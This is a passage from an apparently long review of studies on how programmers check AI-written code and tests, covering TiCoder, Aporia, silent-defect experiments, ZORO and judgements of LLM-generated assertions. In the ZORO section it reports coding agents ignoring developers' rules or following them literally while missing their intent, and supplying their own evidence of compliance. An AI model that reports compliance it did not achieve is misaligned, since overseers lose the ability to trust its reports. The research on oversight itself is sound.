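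People don't guess at random, though. If most wrong choices fell on one tempting program and the questions removed it, the shorter list could explain nearly the whole gain. Fakhoury and colleagues' results on the underscore task are some evidence against this. Three people without tests chose three different wrong programs. Correct answers to the questions removed at most two programs, so at least one of the three would still have seen the program they wrongly chose.

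The tests may also have helped people understand the task. One participant without tests asked whether the product task involved only two neighbouring numbers, and then had to make up an example to explain the question. Participants with tests could point to an example they already had. But the remaining programs all passed the approved tests, so these participants had to read the code or try new inputs to choose between them.

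To separate these explanations, the experiment would have needed two more conditions: one in which participants saw the shortened list without answering any questions, and one in which they answered the questions but still saw all five programs. The distinction hardly matters to someone who only wants a working program, because removing programs is part of what the tool does. It matters more for reviewing the work of a coding agent, which usually delivers a single program. That leaves no list to shorten and no second version whose differences would draw attention to a suspicious line. TiCoder's score would also be 0 for every test, so the agent would need another way to choose its questions.

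### Approving a test and being shown a pass

A programmer who approves a test acts as the test oracle by deciding what the correct output is, which a reviewer who is only told that the code passed its bundled tests does not do. If a test wrongly expects 3 as the median of [1, 2, 3, 4], the reviewer may see only that the code passed, but a programmer using TiCoder has to confirm that 3 is correct before the test is accepted.

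The improvement from 0.40 to 0.84 is weak evidence that a finished suite would help a reviewer, because none of the three assistants presented code with a passing result on tests that the participant had not judged. Dissanayake and colleagues studied that more passive arrangement. In one of their tasks, a function meant to merge overlapping classes in a timetable also merged back-to-back classes, because it used `<=` instead of `<`. The checks passed because they did not cover this case. TiCoder could have prompted the programmer to decide whether back-to-back classes should stay separate, but only if a generated test covered the case. It would have prioritized that test only if the candidate programs gave different results on it.

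Programmers can also come to approve tests without really checking them. No one seems to have published a repeat of the TiCoder experiment with new participants. *Understanding Specification-Driven Code Generation with LLMs* (2026) describes a planned study in which users help define and refine the tests. The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) suggests comparing a few targeted questions with approval of every test, which would show how many interruptions are worthwhile.

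*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest later experiment. Aporia is an assistant that asks the programmer yes-or-no questions before it writes the code, such as whether authors should be able to see who reviewed their papers. It records the answers in a list, turns each one into tests, and runs the tests on the finished code. Fourteen programmers, six of them professionals, each added two features to a web application for managing a conference. They used Aporia for one feature and the coding agent Claude Code for the other. Both tools used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

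Afterwards, participants described what their program allowed, without looking at the code or the application. With Claude Code, 12.1% of the rules they described did not match the program, compared with 4.7% with Aporia. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but anyone could open the PDF of a paper. Here, too, answering questions seems to have helped people know what their program did, this time in an existing code base. Unlike in the TiCoder experiment, it did not significantly reduce their workload.

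The tests themselves probably contributed little to this. Eleven of the 14 participants said they did not always engage with the tests, and one saw them as a way for the agent to check itself. Participants rated the list of decisions 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness and the tests 3.3. A few did use the tests to decide what to try by hand. One participant also admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of the questions.

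Aporia's users approved a sentence, and the agent translated it into assertions that few users read. If the translation is wrong, the test can pass while the code does something the user never agreed to. People in the pilot studies had found the full tests overwhelming, so Kasibatla and colleagues hid each test's code behind a short summary of its input and output. Participants often overlooked the summaries as well.

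## Wrong programs that pass the supplied checks

Aporia's users mostly ignored the tests, but developers who don't read a test still see whether it passed. Dissanayake and colleagues studied what people do when a wrong program passes its tests. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One said they examined an AI's work at first and stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another did not go through much of an agent's work unless something wasn't working. The researchers therefore planted some faults in their experiment that gave no outward sign of failure.

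All 36 participants could program in Python. Six rated themselves as beginners, 23 as intermediate and seven as advanced. Each did six tasks that a gym's booking system might need, such as billing members or building a waiting list. In each task, they asked a coding agent to write one function, and the agent put its code straight into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, question the agent and reopen the list of requirements.

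They could also run a set of hidden checks, but not read them, and the function had to pass before they could hand it over. The instructions warned that the checks covered only the basics, and that a function that passed could still miss a requirement or mishandle an edge case. In each of two rounds, the agent's first version was correct in one task, wrong but passed the checks in another, and wrong and failed them in a third. The order varied between participants. They saw the results of their first three functions before starting the second round.

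### Which faults people found

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task.

| Function | Silent defect | Resolved | Mean confidence (1 to 5) | Mean time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 |
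| Waitlist | Keeps a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first-listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 |
| Attendance | Drops members who attend more than one class from the later lists | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 |
| Conflicts | Merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 |

With different defects, the overall figure could easily have been 20% or 60%. Participants spent longer on the class-merging function, where one of the 12 found the fault, than on billing, where nine did, so time does not explain the differences between tasks. The usual textbook range-merging exercise joins ranges that touch, so the faulty version may have looked right to anyone who remembered that exercise.

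More proficient programmers resolved a larger share of their silent defects, from 16.7% for beginners to 39.1% for intermediate programmers and 57.1% for advanced programmers (p = 0.041). The beginner and advanced groups are small, and their percentages correspond to about 2 of 12 cases and 8 of 14. People who often handed multi-step work to an AI agent were not detectably better at catching its mistakes than people who rarely did.

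Dissanayake and colleagues say that participants readily identified the faults that made the checks fail, but they give no resolution rate for those tasks. A rate would mean little anyway, because participants could not submit a function until its checks passed, and a comment beside the failed check explained what was wrong. These faults were also much cruder. The functions returned nothing, an empty list or the unchanged input, which a single run on the example would usually have shown. Any difference in results between faults that failed the checks and faults that passed them therefore reflects both the failed check and the easier fault.

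### Where the checking went wrong

The billing function adds up what each member owes from a list of approved, refunded and cancelled charges. A simplified version with the silent defect might look like this:

```python
def member_totals(charges):
    totals = {}
    for member, status, amount in charges:
        totals.setdefault(member, 0)
        if status == "approved":
            totals[member] += amount
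        elif status in ("refunded", "cancelled"):
            continue
    return totals
```

The function adds approved charges and skips everything else. Skipping is right for a cancelled charge but wrong for a refund, which should be subtracted. If Ana has an approved charge of 40 and a cancelled one of 25, the function correctly returns 40. If she has an approved charge of 40 and a refund of 40, it also returns 40, but she owes nothing.

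The researchers combined the activity logs with a hand-coded record of what participants asked the agent and which inputs they tried. They could then trace how far each of the 71 cases got.

| Stage | Cases that reached it | What happened to the cases that went no further |
|---|---|---|
| The checks passed | 71 | 6 relied on the pass alone |
| Checked further | 65 | 23 checked only in a general way; 2 resolved the defect by editing the code directly |
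| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 | 5 examined a plausible risk unrelated to the defect |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 5 did not realise what the evidence meant |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 4 did not manage to repair it |
| Resolved the defect | 26 | |

A general check of the billing function might involve rerunning the example from the task description, or asking the agent to "check" the code without saying what to look for. Trying a cancelled charge is more specific, but the function handles cancellations correctly. Only an input with a refund can expose the fault, and the person must then recognize that 40 is wrong. Someone who reads it as the amount Ana was charged could easily miss the error. Subtracting the amount in the branch that now skips it would fix refunds but break cancellations, because Ana's cancelled charge of 25 would then reduce her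 total from 40 to 15.

In only 6 of the 43 unresolved cases did the participant see a pass and stop. In 23 others, the participant kept checking but never looked at anything specific to the task. Some participants handed task-specific checking to the agent as well. One pasted in the instructions and asked it to handle edge cases, and another asked it to write tests and then ran them. Such tests come from the same conversation as the faulty code, and Konstantinou and colleagues' models caught fewer faults under that arrangement.

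One participant found the defect in the tags function after noticing that the supplied example didn't include the same tag in upper and lower case. The participant tried that case and saw the function fail. The useful step was comparing the requirements with what the checks had covered, though participants could only guess at that coverage because the checks were hidden.

The result would have been slightly better if participants had only needed to reject a faulty function. Two people edited the code directly, and adding them to the 30 cases in which participants recognized the fault gives 32 of 71, or 45%.

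### Why the second round went better

Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. In both rounds, they kept checking after the program passed the supplied checks in about 91% of cases. They examined a task-specific risk in 18 cases in the first round and 22 in the second, and produced evidence that revealed the defect in 15 and 20 cases respectively. They failed to recognise the defect despite this evidence in 4 of the 15 cases in the first round and 1 of the 20 in the second. After adjustment for differences between tasks, the improvements in recognition (p = 0.005) and resolution (p = 0.009) were statistically significant, but those at the earlier stages were not.

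Between the rounds, 26 of the 36 participants learned that a function they had handed over was wrong even though it had passed the checks. One said that failing a task after feeling sure of all three made them suspect a trap, so they checked more thoroughly. Practice with the interface may also have helped, and its effect can't be separated from that of learning about the failures. Outside a laboratory, developers seldom learn within an hour which of the programs they accepted were wrong, and their agents' first versions are seldom wrong as often as they were here, two times out of three. These participants were therefore probably more suspicious than developers in ordinary work, especially in the second round.

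### Confidence, care and time

People missed 43 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. On average, they were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they resolved one (4.12 versus 4.30 in the first round, and 3.94 versus 4.22 in the second). Learning the results for their first three functions did not significantly lower their confidence.

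An overall confidence rating of about 4 was defensible, because if participants handed over correct functions in all the other tasks, about 80% of their work was right. But their confidence was about the same for the wrong functions as for the rest, so a manager who reviewed only the functions the programmer felt unsure about would have missed most of the defects.

Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked each function, and these ratings were more informative. They averaged 4.14 when people resolved the defect and 3.49 when they missed it (p = 0.023). Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher for the one they resolved. The ratings were useful only for comparing one person's checks with each other, because people who generally rated themselves highly were no more careful than others. Finding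 a bug also gives people good reason to feel thorough, so the ratings may partly reflect that success.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on functions whose defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those whose defects they missed. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They were not typing for 62% of the time when they resolved the defect and 43% when they missed it. They may have been pausing to read or think, but waiting for the agent would look the same in the log. Heart rate and breathing did not distinguish the two outcomes, and eye movements did not do so reliably.

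### Scrutiny after a visible failure

One interviewed user said that discovering an invented citation "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to check things. A failed check might similarly prompt people to check their next task more carefully. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between (p = 0.046).

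Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive rather than conclusive, mainly because the 11 cases came from only six people. The two groups also had only two tasks in common, the equipment and waitlist functions. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for each task's average difficulty (p = 0.020), but each average comes from about a dozen cases, including some of those being compared. The groups' 12 and 1 successes total 13, but the 40% that the paper reports for the same 35 cases implies 14. If the extra success belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles.

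Even at face value, these numbers do not show that a visible failure improves detection. Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round, and 12 of 24 is not clearly higher than that (p ≈ 0.4). The contrast comes mostly from the unusually low 1 in 11. The 39% is also not a clean baseline, because each participant met the three kinds of task in the same order in both rounds. Half of those cases therefore came from the second round, after the participant had seen a visible failure in the first.

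If users check code less carefully after a single success, better agents will make the problem worse, because their users will rarely have just seen a failure. A study with longer runs of successes could test this, ideally by placing the same silent defect after different numbers of successes since the last failure.

### The missing comparison

Every task came with checks, so the 39% estimates only d1, the detection rate when participants see a passing result. Without a matching d0, it cannot show whether a pass made anyone review the code less carefully. Oertel and colleagues' participants found 67% of the errors in unfamiliar code by reading alone, but the gap between the two rates could easily have arisen even if the checks had no effect. Those participants knew that every method contained errors and only had to mark them, and the errors themselves were different.

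The researchers supplied the checks, so the result applies to tests bundled by the agent only if people react to both kinds in the same way. People might trust the agent's own tests less, or they might read them and notice a gap, which participants in this study had no chance to do. The warning about basic functionality probably encouraged extra checking. The paper also gives no figure for how often participants needlessly changed a correct function, so the downside of greater suspicion is unknown.

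No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned reviewers to see the same AI-generated program with or without a passing test suite. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) lists how to evaluate verification methods as an open question, and notes that unit tests may not suit the task or the user's expertise.

Several experiments have tested how people judge AI-written code, but they did not vary whether the code came with a passing test suite. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compares its own survey with earlier experiments of this kind. In the largest, Singh and others asked 385 developers whether to accept a code revision, and varied the code's complexity and whether the revision was labelled as written by a human or an AI. The label had no clear effect, but people accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex. An older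 experiment by Huang and others, with 37 students, found that people accepted changes slightly less often when they were labelled as machine-written.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked survey respondents how willing they would be to accept a code change that had passed its automated checks, without further explanation. For added tests, 79.5% were willing if a person had written the change and 61.5% if an AI had. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI's version lower and 21 rated it higher. By their own account, then, reviewers treat AI-written and human-written changes differently even when both have passed. Because all the changes had passed, the survey can't show how much passing affected the ratings.

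*Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (Cambronero, Shen et al., 2019) reports a related experiment from before language models wrote much code. Two groups of developers repaired faulty C programs, and both knew which line was wrong. One group also received five machine-made patches for each fault. All five had passed an automatic validation step, but only one was correct, so the other four were in effect silent defects. The group with patches produced no more correct repairs than the other and was no faster. The experiment varied whether developers received patches, but did not vary the evidence that the patches worked.

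*Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) mentions a controlled experiment by Spadini and others in which reviewers read the changed tests before the changed code. This had no significant effect on the overall number or quality of their comments, but being told that the tests passed could have quite a different effect. *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews* (2018) found in project records that participation in a review was related to whether earlier automated builds had succeeded, and suggests that a pass may give reviewers the confidence to take part. A pass could therefore draw reviewers to a change as well as make them less careful. However, the relationship may not be causal, because easy changes may be both more likely to pass and more pleasant to review.

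The nearest evidence on displaying supporting information comes from outside programming. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines an agent that answers questions by using a web browser. One of its studies had 12 people judge the agent's answers, and compared the agent's usual log of steps with a new display listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with the new display, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations.

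In these studies, people who wrongly accepted an answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A passing suite could reassure a code reviewer similarly. With only 12 participants, the effect sizes are very uncertain. The comparison is also imperfect, because a person has to read and think about a list of assumptions but can absorb a pass in a second. The studies make it more plausible that a pass raises confidence without improving detection, but they can't be used to estimate d0 − d1.

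### When the agent must prove it followed the rules

A study of ZORO, a system for "vibe coding", includes tests written by the agent itself. In vibe coding, people direct an agent in ordinary language and leave it to write the code. These developers often keep a file of standing rules, such as "always ask before introducing a new color", but agents often ignore them. ZORO attaches the relevant rules to each step of the agent's plan. For rules that the developer marks as strict, the agent must submit evidence, such as the lines of code that follow the rule, before it can mark the step as complete. For rules marked as testable, it must also run a unit test. A panel shows the developer the evidence for each rule as the agent works.

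In *ZORO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 12 experienced programmers thought aloud while using the ZORO system with the coding agent Codex on two tasks each. Nine initially doubted that an agent would follow their rules but became more confident during the session. One, a doctoral student in machine learning, normally checked an agent's work in stages, such as by looking at data types and running each step on dummy data. He wrote these checks as rules and had ZORO enforce them. When every rule passed, he said he was "shocked because I'm usually the manager and I don't trust it."

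This kind of change would lower d1, and here the agent had supplied the evidence about its own work. The change may have been justified, since someone whose checks now run automatically has less need to do them by hand. The panel also helped people find faults. One participant whose heatmaps would not load used the evidence to trace the problem to a rule that contained the wrong path to a font file. The study had no comparison group and planted no faults, so it cannot show whether people with less doubt also missed more faults.

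Participants also relaxed their enforcement. Of the 77 rules they had enforced in the first task, they enforced 56 again in the second. One explained that she would stop enforcing a rule after seeing it pass, as long as she could look up when the agent had used it. Ma and colleagues warn that the evidence does not guarantee that the agent followed a rule, and that developers who trust it too much risk false confidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly reports that experienced developers overseeing agents tend to assume that code is correct if it passes unit tests.

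In a separate technical test, Ma and colleagues had another agent, Cline, build nine features with Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without ZORO, and two software engineers judged the results. The agent followed 51% of the rules without ZORO and 80% with the full system, which required it to submit proof for the rules before finishing a step. So a developer who took this proof to mean that the agent had followed every rule would have been wrong about roughly one rule in five, although the engineers counted a rule as broken if the agent violated it even once. The engineers also judged only 77% of the required functionality to be complete.

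Many of the failures came from rules worded so that the agent could follow them literally but miss their intention. ZORO worked best for rules about what the agent should do while working, such as asking for permission, where compliance rose from 35% to 87%. For rules about how the code should look, compliance rose from 59% to 75%. Another participant in the user study had set a code rule against unnecessary error handling, and visibly relaxed when the panel confirmed that the agent had followed it. He said that with such proof, "you don't have to look inside the codebase."

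## Whether programmers notice that a machine-written test is wrong

A wrong test can hide a bug or lead a developer to break correct code, unless someone notices the mistake in the test. For example, the median of [1, 2, 3, 4] is 2.5. If a test expects 3, a faulty function that returns 3 passes and a correct function fails. A developer who trusts the test may then change the correct function to return 3.

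The problem is older than language models. In *Understanding User Understanding*, Staats, Hong and colleagues studied how people judge whether machine-generated program invariants (conditions that always hold while a program runs) are correct. A tool that extracts invariants from a few runs can include conditions that only happened to hold in those runs, so a person has to check which ones are correct before using them as test oracles.

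### Tests copied from the program's own behaviour

*Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* (Fraser, Staats and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments with 97 people in total, mostly computer science students. Participants tested Java classes (self-contained units of a program), each with five planted faults, and had an hour per class. In the first experiment, some wrote all their tests by hand and others started from tests generated by a tool called EvoSuite. In the second, everyone tested one class each way.

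EvoSuite generates tests by searching, without a language model. It tries many sequences of calls and inputs and keeps those that together reach as many of the program's branches as possible. A branch is one outcome of a decision such as an `if`. EvoSuite then runs each test and writes the results into assertions. To choose which results to include, it makes small changes to the class and keeps the results that those changes affect.

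Like any tool that takes its expected results from the code under test, EvoSuite has no independent source of correct answers. If a faulty fraction class squares 3/2 and gets 9/2 instead of 9/4, EvoSuite writes an assertion that expects 4.5, and the test passes. The test reveals the fault only after someone who knows the answer should be 2.25 corrects the assertion.

Fraser and colleagues told participants to edit any generated test that revealed a fault so that it failed, and to delete any tests they did not understand or like. Each class had documentation describing what the class should do.

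### What people did with the copied errors

In the first experiment, the tool worked as designed. It raised the median branch coverage of Option, a class that stores the settings for a command-line option such as `--all`, from 21% to 86%. But people who used it found an average of 0.4 of the five faults in that class, compared with 0.9 for people who tested by hand. The second experiment had 12 people for each combination of class and method. The table gives their averages. A wrong test is one that fails on the correct version of the class.

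| Class | Branch coverage, by hand / EvoSuite | Faults found out of 5, by hand / EvoSuite | Wrong tests left at the end, by hand / EvoSuite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option (command-line options) | 19% / 82% | 0.58 / 0.33 | 1.6 / 10.5 |
| DocType (document headers) | 27% / 81% | 1.00 / 0.83 | 2.1 / 3.2 |
| Rational (fractions) | 82% / 83% | 1.17 / 1.92 | 9.5 / 5.1 |
| ArrayIntList (lists of integers) | 50% / 79% | 0.08 / 0.75 | 1.8 / 2.5 |

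None of the differences in the number of faults found was statistically significant. Averaged over the four classes, people found 0.96 faults with the tool and 0.71 by hand. With groups this small, the results fit anything from no benefit to half a fault more per person.

For the first experiment, Fraser and colleagues calculated how many faults the starting tests would have exposed if someone had corrected every wrong assertion. The result was 3.0 faults for Option, where the tool's users found 0.4, and 2.9 for the fraction class, where they found 2.3. The gap may be larger for Option because people have to study its documentation to know how it should behave, while most can work out the square of 3/2. Fraser and colleagues similarly suggest that generated tests become harder to use as the class becomes harder to understand.

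On Option, the tool's users finished the first experiment with an average of 8.5 wrong tests out of 47, and the second with 10.5 out of 36. In the first experiment, the number of wrong tests did not fall over the hour. Manual testers started with no wrong tests but added some as they worked. For the fraction class, they ended the second experiment with almost twice as many as the tool's users, but in the first experiment the tool's users ended with more, so the comparison was not consistent across experiments.

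Some generated tests were hard to judge even when the expected value was right. One test created a document header with the random text "MGRFCXLD" in all three fields, set the name to the same text, and checked that this text appeared in the printed description. The test would pass even if the function for setting the name did nothing, because the name already had that value. Comparing the strings would not reveal this problem.

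In the first experiment, a configuration error prevented EvoSuite from loading a file that DocType needed, so many of the tests it generated for DocType expected an error that never occurred when participants ran them. No participant pointed out the problem. Many deleted five to ten tests in the first ten minutes, so they probably saw that individual tests were wrong, but they were unwilling to throw out the whole set. Within half an hour, participants writing tests by hand had covered more of the class than most EvoSuite users did in the full session.

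The tool does not seem to have made people overconfident. After using it, 19 of 73 respondents agreed that they were certain they had found all the bugs, compared with 22 of 72 after testing by hand. Confirming a suggested assertion may well be easier than adding one to a generated test, as 54 of 72 respondents agreed, but participants still did not correct many of the wrong assertions.

### Judging an assertion that should hold for every input

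EvoSuite's users had to read the class, run tests and decide what to keep. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked for only one judgement. They showed 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, a short function with a description and an assertion about its result. They asked participants to assume that the code was right and say whether the assertion described it correctly.

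The 26 functions came from HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks, and older OpenAI models wrote the assertions. Each function had one correct and one incorrect assertion. The researchers assigned each person ten items and analysed 719 judgements, after dropping 18 answers given in under 20 seconds.

These assertions are postconditions, which state what must be true of a function's result for every valid input. One function, `common`, takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. With the variables renamed, its two assertions were:

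```python
# correct
assert all(x in a and x in b for x in result) and result == sorted(set(result))

# incorrect
assert result == sorted([x for x in a if x in b and result.count(x) == 1])
```

For the lists `a = [1, 1, 2]` and `b = [1, 4]`, the correct result is [1]. The incorrect assertion builds a list of every element of `a` that is also in `b` and appears once in the result. Both 1s in `a` qualify, so the assertion compares [1, 1] with [1] and raises an error even though the program is correct.

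Of the people who saw the correct assertion, 92% recognised it as correct, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one recognised it as incorrect. This was the largest gap for any function, though both groups were small, and the percentages probably represent 12 of 13 people and 1 of 10. For `match_parens`, a function about brackets, participants did better on the incorrect assertion, which 82% recognised, than on the correct one, which only 18% did. Across all the functions, participants correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones (p < 0.001).

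In this experiment, an assertion counts as correct if it never raises an error on a right result, even if it also accepts some wrong ones. Both assertions for `common` would pass a function that always returned an empty list. Approving an incorrect assertion therefore means approving a check that can reject good code, which is a different mistake from overlooking a defect that raises no error.

A function and its assertion can contain the same mistake, as another of Kaufman and Murali's examples shows. The function should return True if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. A model's assertion for it ignores pairs of equal numbers, when it should only avoid comparing an element with itself. For the list [1.0, 1.0] and a threshold of 0.5, the assertion raises an error if the function correctly returns True. A function with the same mistake would return False,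 and the assertion would pass because it checks nothing when the result is False. If one model wrote both the function and the assertion, a reviewer could easily receive this pair.

### What an accuracy of 49% means

Participants could tell correct assertions from incorrect ones slightly better than chance, but they leaned towards answering "correct". They called 74% of the correct assertions correct, and 51% of the incorrect ones. They therefore recognised 49% of the incorrect assertions, about as many as a coin toss would, even though they answered "correct" about 62% of the time. Someone who answered at random but said "correct" that often would have been right about 62% of the correct assertions and 38% of the incorrect ones, which is 11 or 12 percentage points worse than participants did on each.

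The odds ratio of 2.94 measures how much better programmers judged correct assertions than incorrect ones. Their odds of being right were about 2.8 to 1 for correct assertions and just under 1 to 1 for incorrect ones. The ratio would be 1 for anyone who did equally well on both, whether they were right 60% or 95% of the time.

Signal detection theory offers a standard way to separate ability from bias. It assumes that each assertion gives the reader some impression of correctness, which varies from item to item, and that the reader answers "correct" when the impression is strong enough. If the impressions follow two normal curves of equal width, one for correct and one for incorrect assertions, the distance between the centres of the curves is

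*d′* = *z*(0.74) − *z*(0.51) ≈ 0.6 standard deviations,

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A reader with the same ability and no lean would be right about 62% of the time on both kinds.

In this model, bias accounts for the whole gap between the 74% of correct assertions people accepted and the 49% of incorrect ones they caught, but removing it would not make people good judges. They would catch 62% of the incorrect assertions, but would also wrongly reject 38% of the correct ones instead of 26%. This does not prove that bias is the cause, because the model can fit any pair of rates with some mixture of ability and bias. Incorrect assertions could also be harder to judge.

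Kaufman and Murali suggest that people may miss errors because they are inclined to accept what an AI writes, or because finding an error may take more thought than confirming that there is none. The experiment had no human-written assertions for comparison, so it can't show whether AI authorship mattered. People who recognised an incorrect assertion took an average of 123 seconds to respond, while people who accepted one took 97. For correct assertions, the time was about the same whether the answer was right or wrong. Extra time may help people find errors, but someone who has spotted a problem may also take longer to confirm it.

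Programmers were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, with average confidence between 3.98 and 4.14 out of 5 for both kinds of assertion. Programming experience, skill in Python and experience with assertions did not predict accuracy either, whereas Dissanayake and colleagues had found that more proficient programmers resolved more silent defects.

As a rough illustration, suppose that 10 of an agent's 100 assertions are wrong and a reviewer judges them at these rates. The reviewer approves about 67 of the 90 correct assertions and 5 of the 10 wrong ones, so 7% of the approved assertions are wrong, down from 10% before the review. The reviewer also rejects 28 assertions, 23 or 24 of which were correct. A developer might reasonably decide that the review is not worth two minutes per assertion.

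### Explanations that leave something out

An obvious remedy is to have the model explain each assertion in plain language. Kaufman and Murali preregistered the prediction that this would help. They showed each assertion either without a comment or with one that matched it exactly, added a condition, left a condition out, or both added one and left one out.

Comments did not improve accuracy overall, and neither did exact comments when considered separately. An exact comment describes what the assertion checks, including any mistake in it. For the incorrect assertion about `common`, an exact comment would describe a list built from every matching element of `a`. To notice the mistake, the reader would still have to think of a list with a repeated element.

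People were less likely to be right when a comment left out a condition than when it was exact (odds ratio 0.58, p = 0.037). They were right 54% of the time with these incomplete comments and 63% with no comment, though the researchers treat this comparison as anecdotal. The incomplete comments raised confidence from 3.99 with no comment to 4.25 (p = 0.005). The evidence on accuracy is fairly weak because it comes from one of several possible comparisons and the researchers did not correct for that.

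If the effect is real, it is probably because a shorter description sounds closer to the request. "The result contains the shared elements in sorted order" is a fair summary of what `common` should do, but it omits the part of the assertion that is wrong. Short summaries of tests, such as those Aporia showed in place of the code, nearly always omit something.

Participants also took longer to respond when there was a comment. The typical response took 94 seconds without one and between 105 and 115 seconds with one, depending on the kind of comment. Participants may have spent the extra time comparing the comment with the assertion, which can show whether the two agree but not whether either matches the function.

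Participants also rated how completely each assertion captured the function's behaviour. Completeness matters more to a reviewer worried about silent defects, because an incomplete assertion lets wrong programs through. For the correct assertions, Kaufman and Murali compared these ratings with the share of deliberately broken programs that each assertion catches. The two were weakly correlated (rank correlation 0.18, p < 0.001). Under the usual statistical assumptions, this means the higher of two ratings belongs to the assertion that catches more broken programs about 56% of the time. People use rating scales differently, which lowers the correlation, so individuals may rank assertions somewhat better than this.

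Kaufman and Murali conclude that developers have an intuitive understanding of completeness. The ratings contain some information. For example, correct assertions had a higher average rating than incorrect ones (2.66 against 2.35). But the ratings contain too little information for a developer to rely on them when deciding whether a particular test suite is thorough enough.

### How developers reached a verdict

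To find out why people missed errors, Kaufman and Murali asked ten more developers to think aloud while judging five assertions each. They chose the three functions with the largest gaps between correct and incorrect assertions and the two with the smallest. Every assertion came with an exact comment.

Many of the developers looked in the assertion for a match to each condition in the description. This works well when a condition is missing. One incorrect assertion did not check that its inputs were integers, and a developer noticed at once. The incorrect assertion for `common` is much harder to catch this way because every condition seems to be there. It sorts, it checks both lists, and `result.count(x) == 1` looks like the check for repeats. The error shows up only when someone works through a list that contains the same element twice.

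Developers used such counterexamples in 18 of the 29 cases in which they judged an assertion incorrect. In 14 of those 18, they already suspected an error and wanted to confirm it. They were wrong in 7 of the 12 judgements that relied at least partly on intuition, compared with 4 of the other 38.

The developers saw 30 incorrect assertions and 20 correct ones. They called 29 incorrect and made 11 mistakes, so they must have missed 6 of the incorrect assertions and wrongly rejected 5 of the correct ones. They therefore recognised 80% of the incorrect assertions and 75% of the correct ones, compared with averages of 49% and 66% for the same five functions in the main experiment. The paper does not discuss this comparison.

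The group of ten was small, and nine of them had more than five years of experience. But experience did not predict accuracy among the 86 survey participants, and exact comments had not helped them either. The most plausible reason for the gap is that the ten had to explain their reasoning to a researcher, which makes it awkward to accept an assertion after a glance. If so, the 49% partly reflects how much effort people make in an online survey, and developers can judge assertions considerably better when something makes them work through each one. A developer checking dozens of generated tests alone probably behaves more like the survey participants.

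### One example or a general rule

Most tests that accompany generated code are simpler than these postconditions. They give one input and one expected output, so the reader doesn't have to search for an input that breaks a rule. The mistake in the assertion for `common` would be much easier to see in this form:

```python
assert common([1, 1, 2], [1, 4]) == [1, 1]
```

Anyone who remembers that the result must not contain repeats can see that [1, 1] is wrong. In the TiCoder experiment, everyone who saw certain simple tests of this kind judged them correctly. Similarly, in Kaufman and Murali's exploratory analysis, participants had about twice the odds of a right answer on assertions that contained arithmetic equalities or checked the type of a value. They seemed to do worse on assertions of the form "if this, then that" (odds ratio 0.69, p = 0.05).

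The 49% therefore probably overstates the difficulty of judging ordinary tests, but no study seems to have shown people the same mistakes in both forms. Some evidence points the other way. Barnaby and colleagues' participants were better at choosing between general descriptions than at working out the output for a given input, although those descriptions were in plain language, not code. EvoSuite's assertions also described single cases with concrete values, and people left many wrong ones in place, but they had up to 47 tests to check at once, some full of random text, for a class that was new to them.

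A single example is easier to judge because it covers less. The test above covers one pair of lists, and a reviewer who approves ten such tests still has to ask which cases are missing. A tool could combine both forms by running a postcondition on many small inputs and showing the reviewer one where the code and the postcondition disagree. For `common`, almost any input with a repeated shared element would reveal a disagreement. The reviewer would only have to decide whether [1] or [1, 1] is right. This would not help if the code and the postcondition shared the same mistake, because they would agree on the wrong result.

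### Testing with a language model's help

A language model can take expected values from a description instead of from the code's behaviour, so its tests do not have to repeat the program's errors as EvoSuite's do. *Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (Ramler, Straubinger and colleagues, 2025) repeated a 2012 experiment, this time with students using language models. Thirty master's students had an hour to look for 37 defects planted in a Java library for storing collections of data. They chose their own models, mostly ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. The comparison group was the 48 students who had written their tests by hand in the original study.

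The students with language models found an average of 6.5 defects, compared with 3.7 for those without (p = 0.013), and wrote more than twice as many tests. They also left an average of 5.1 false alarms (tests that fail although the code they test is right), compared with 2.7. False alarms made up a similar share of the tests in both groups, 8.6% with models and 10.0% without, but the students with models had more tests to check.

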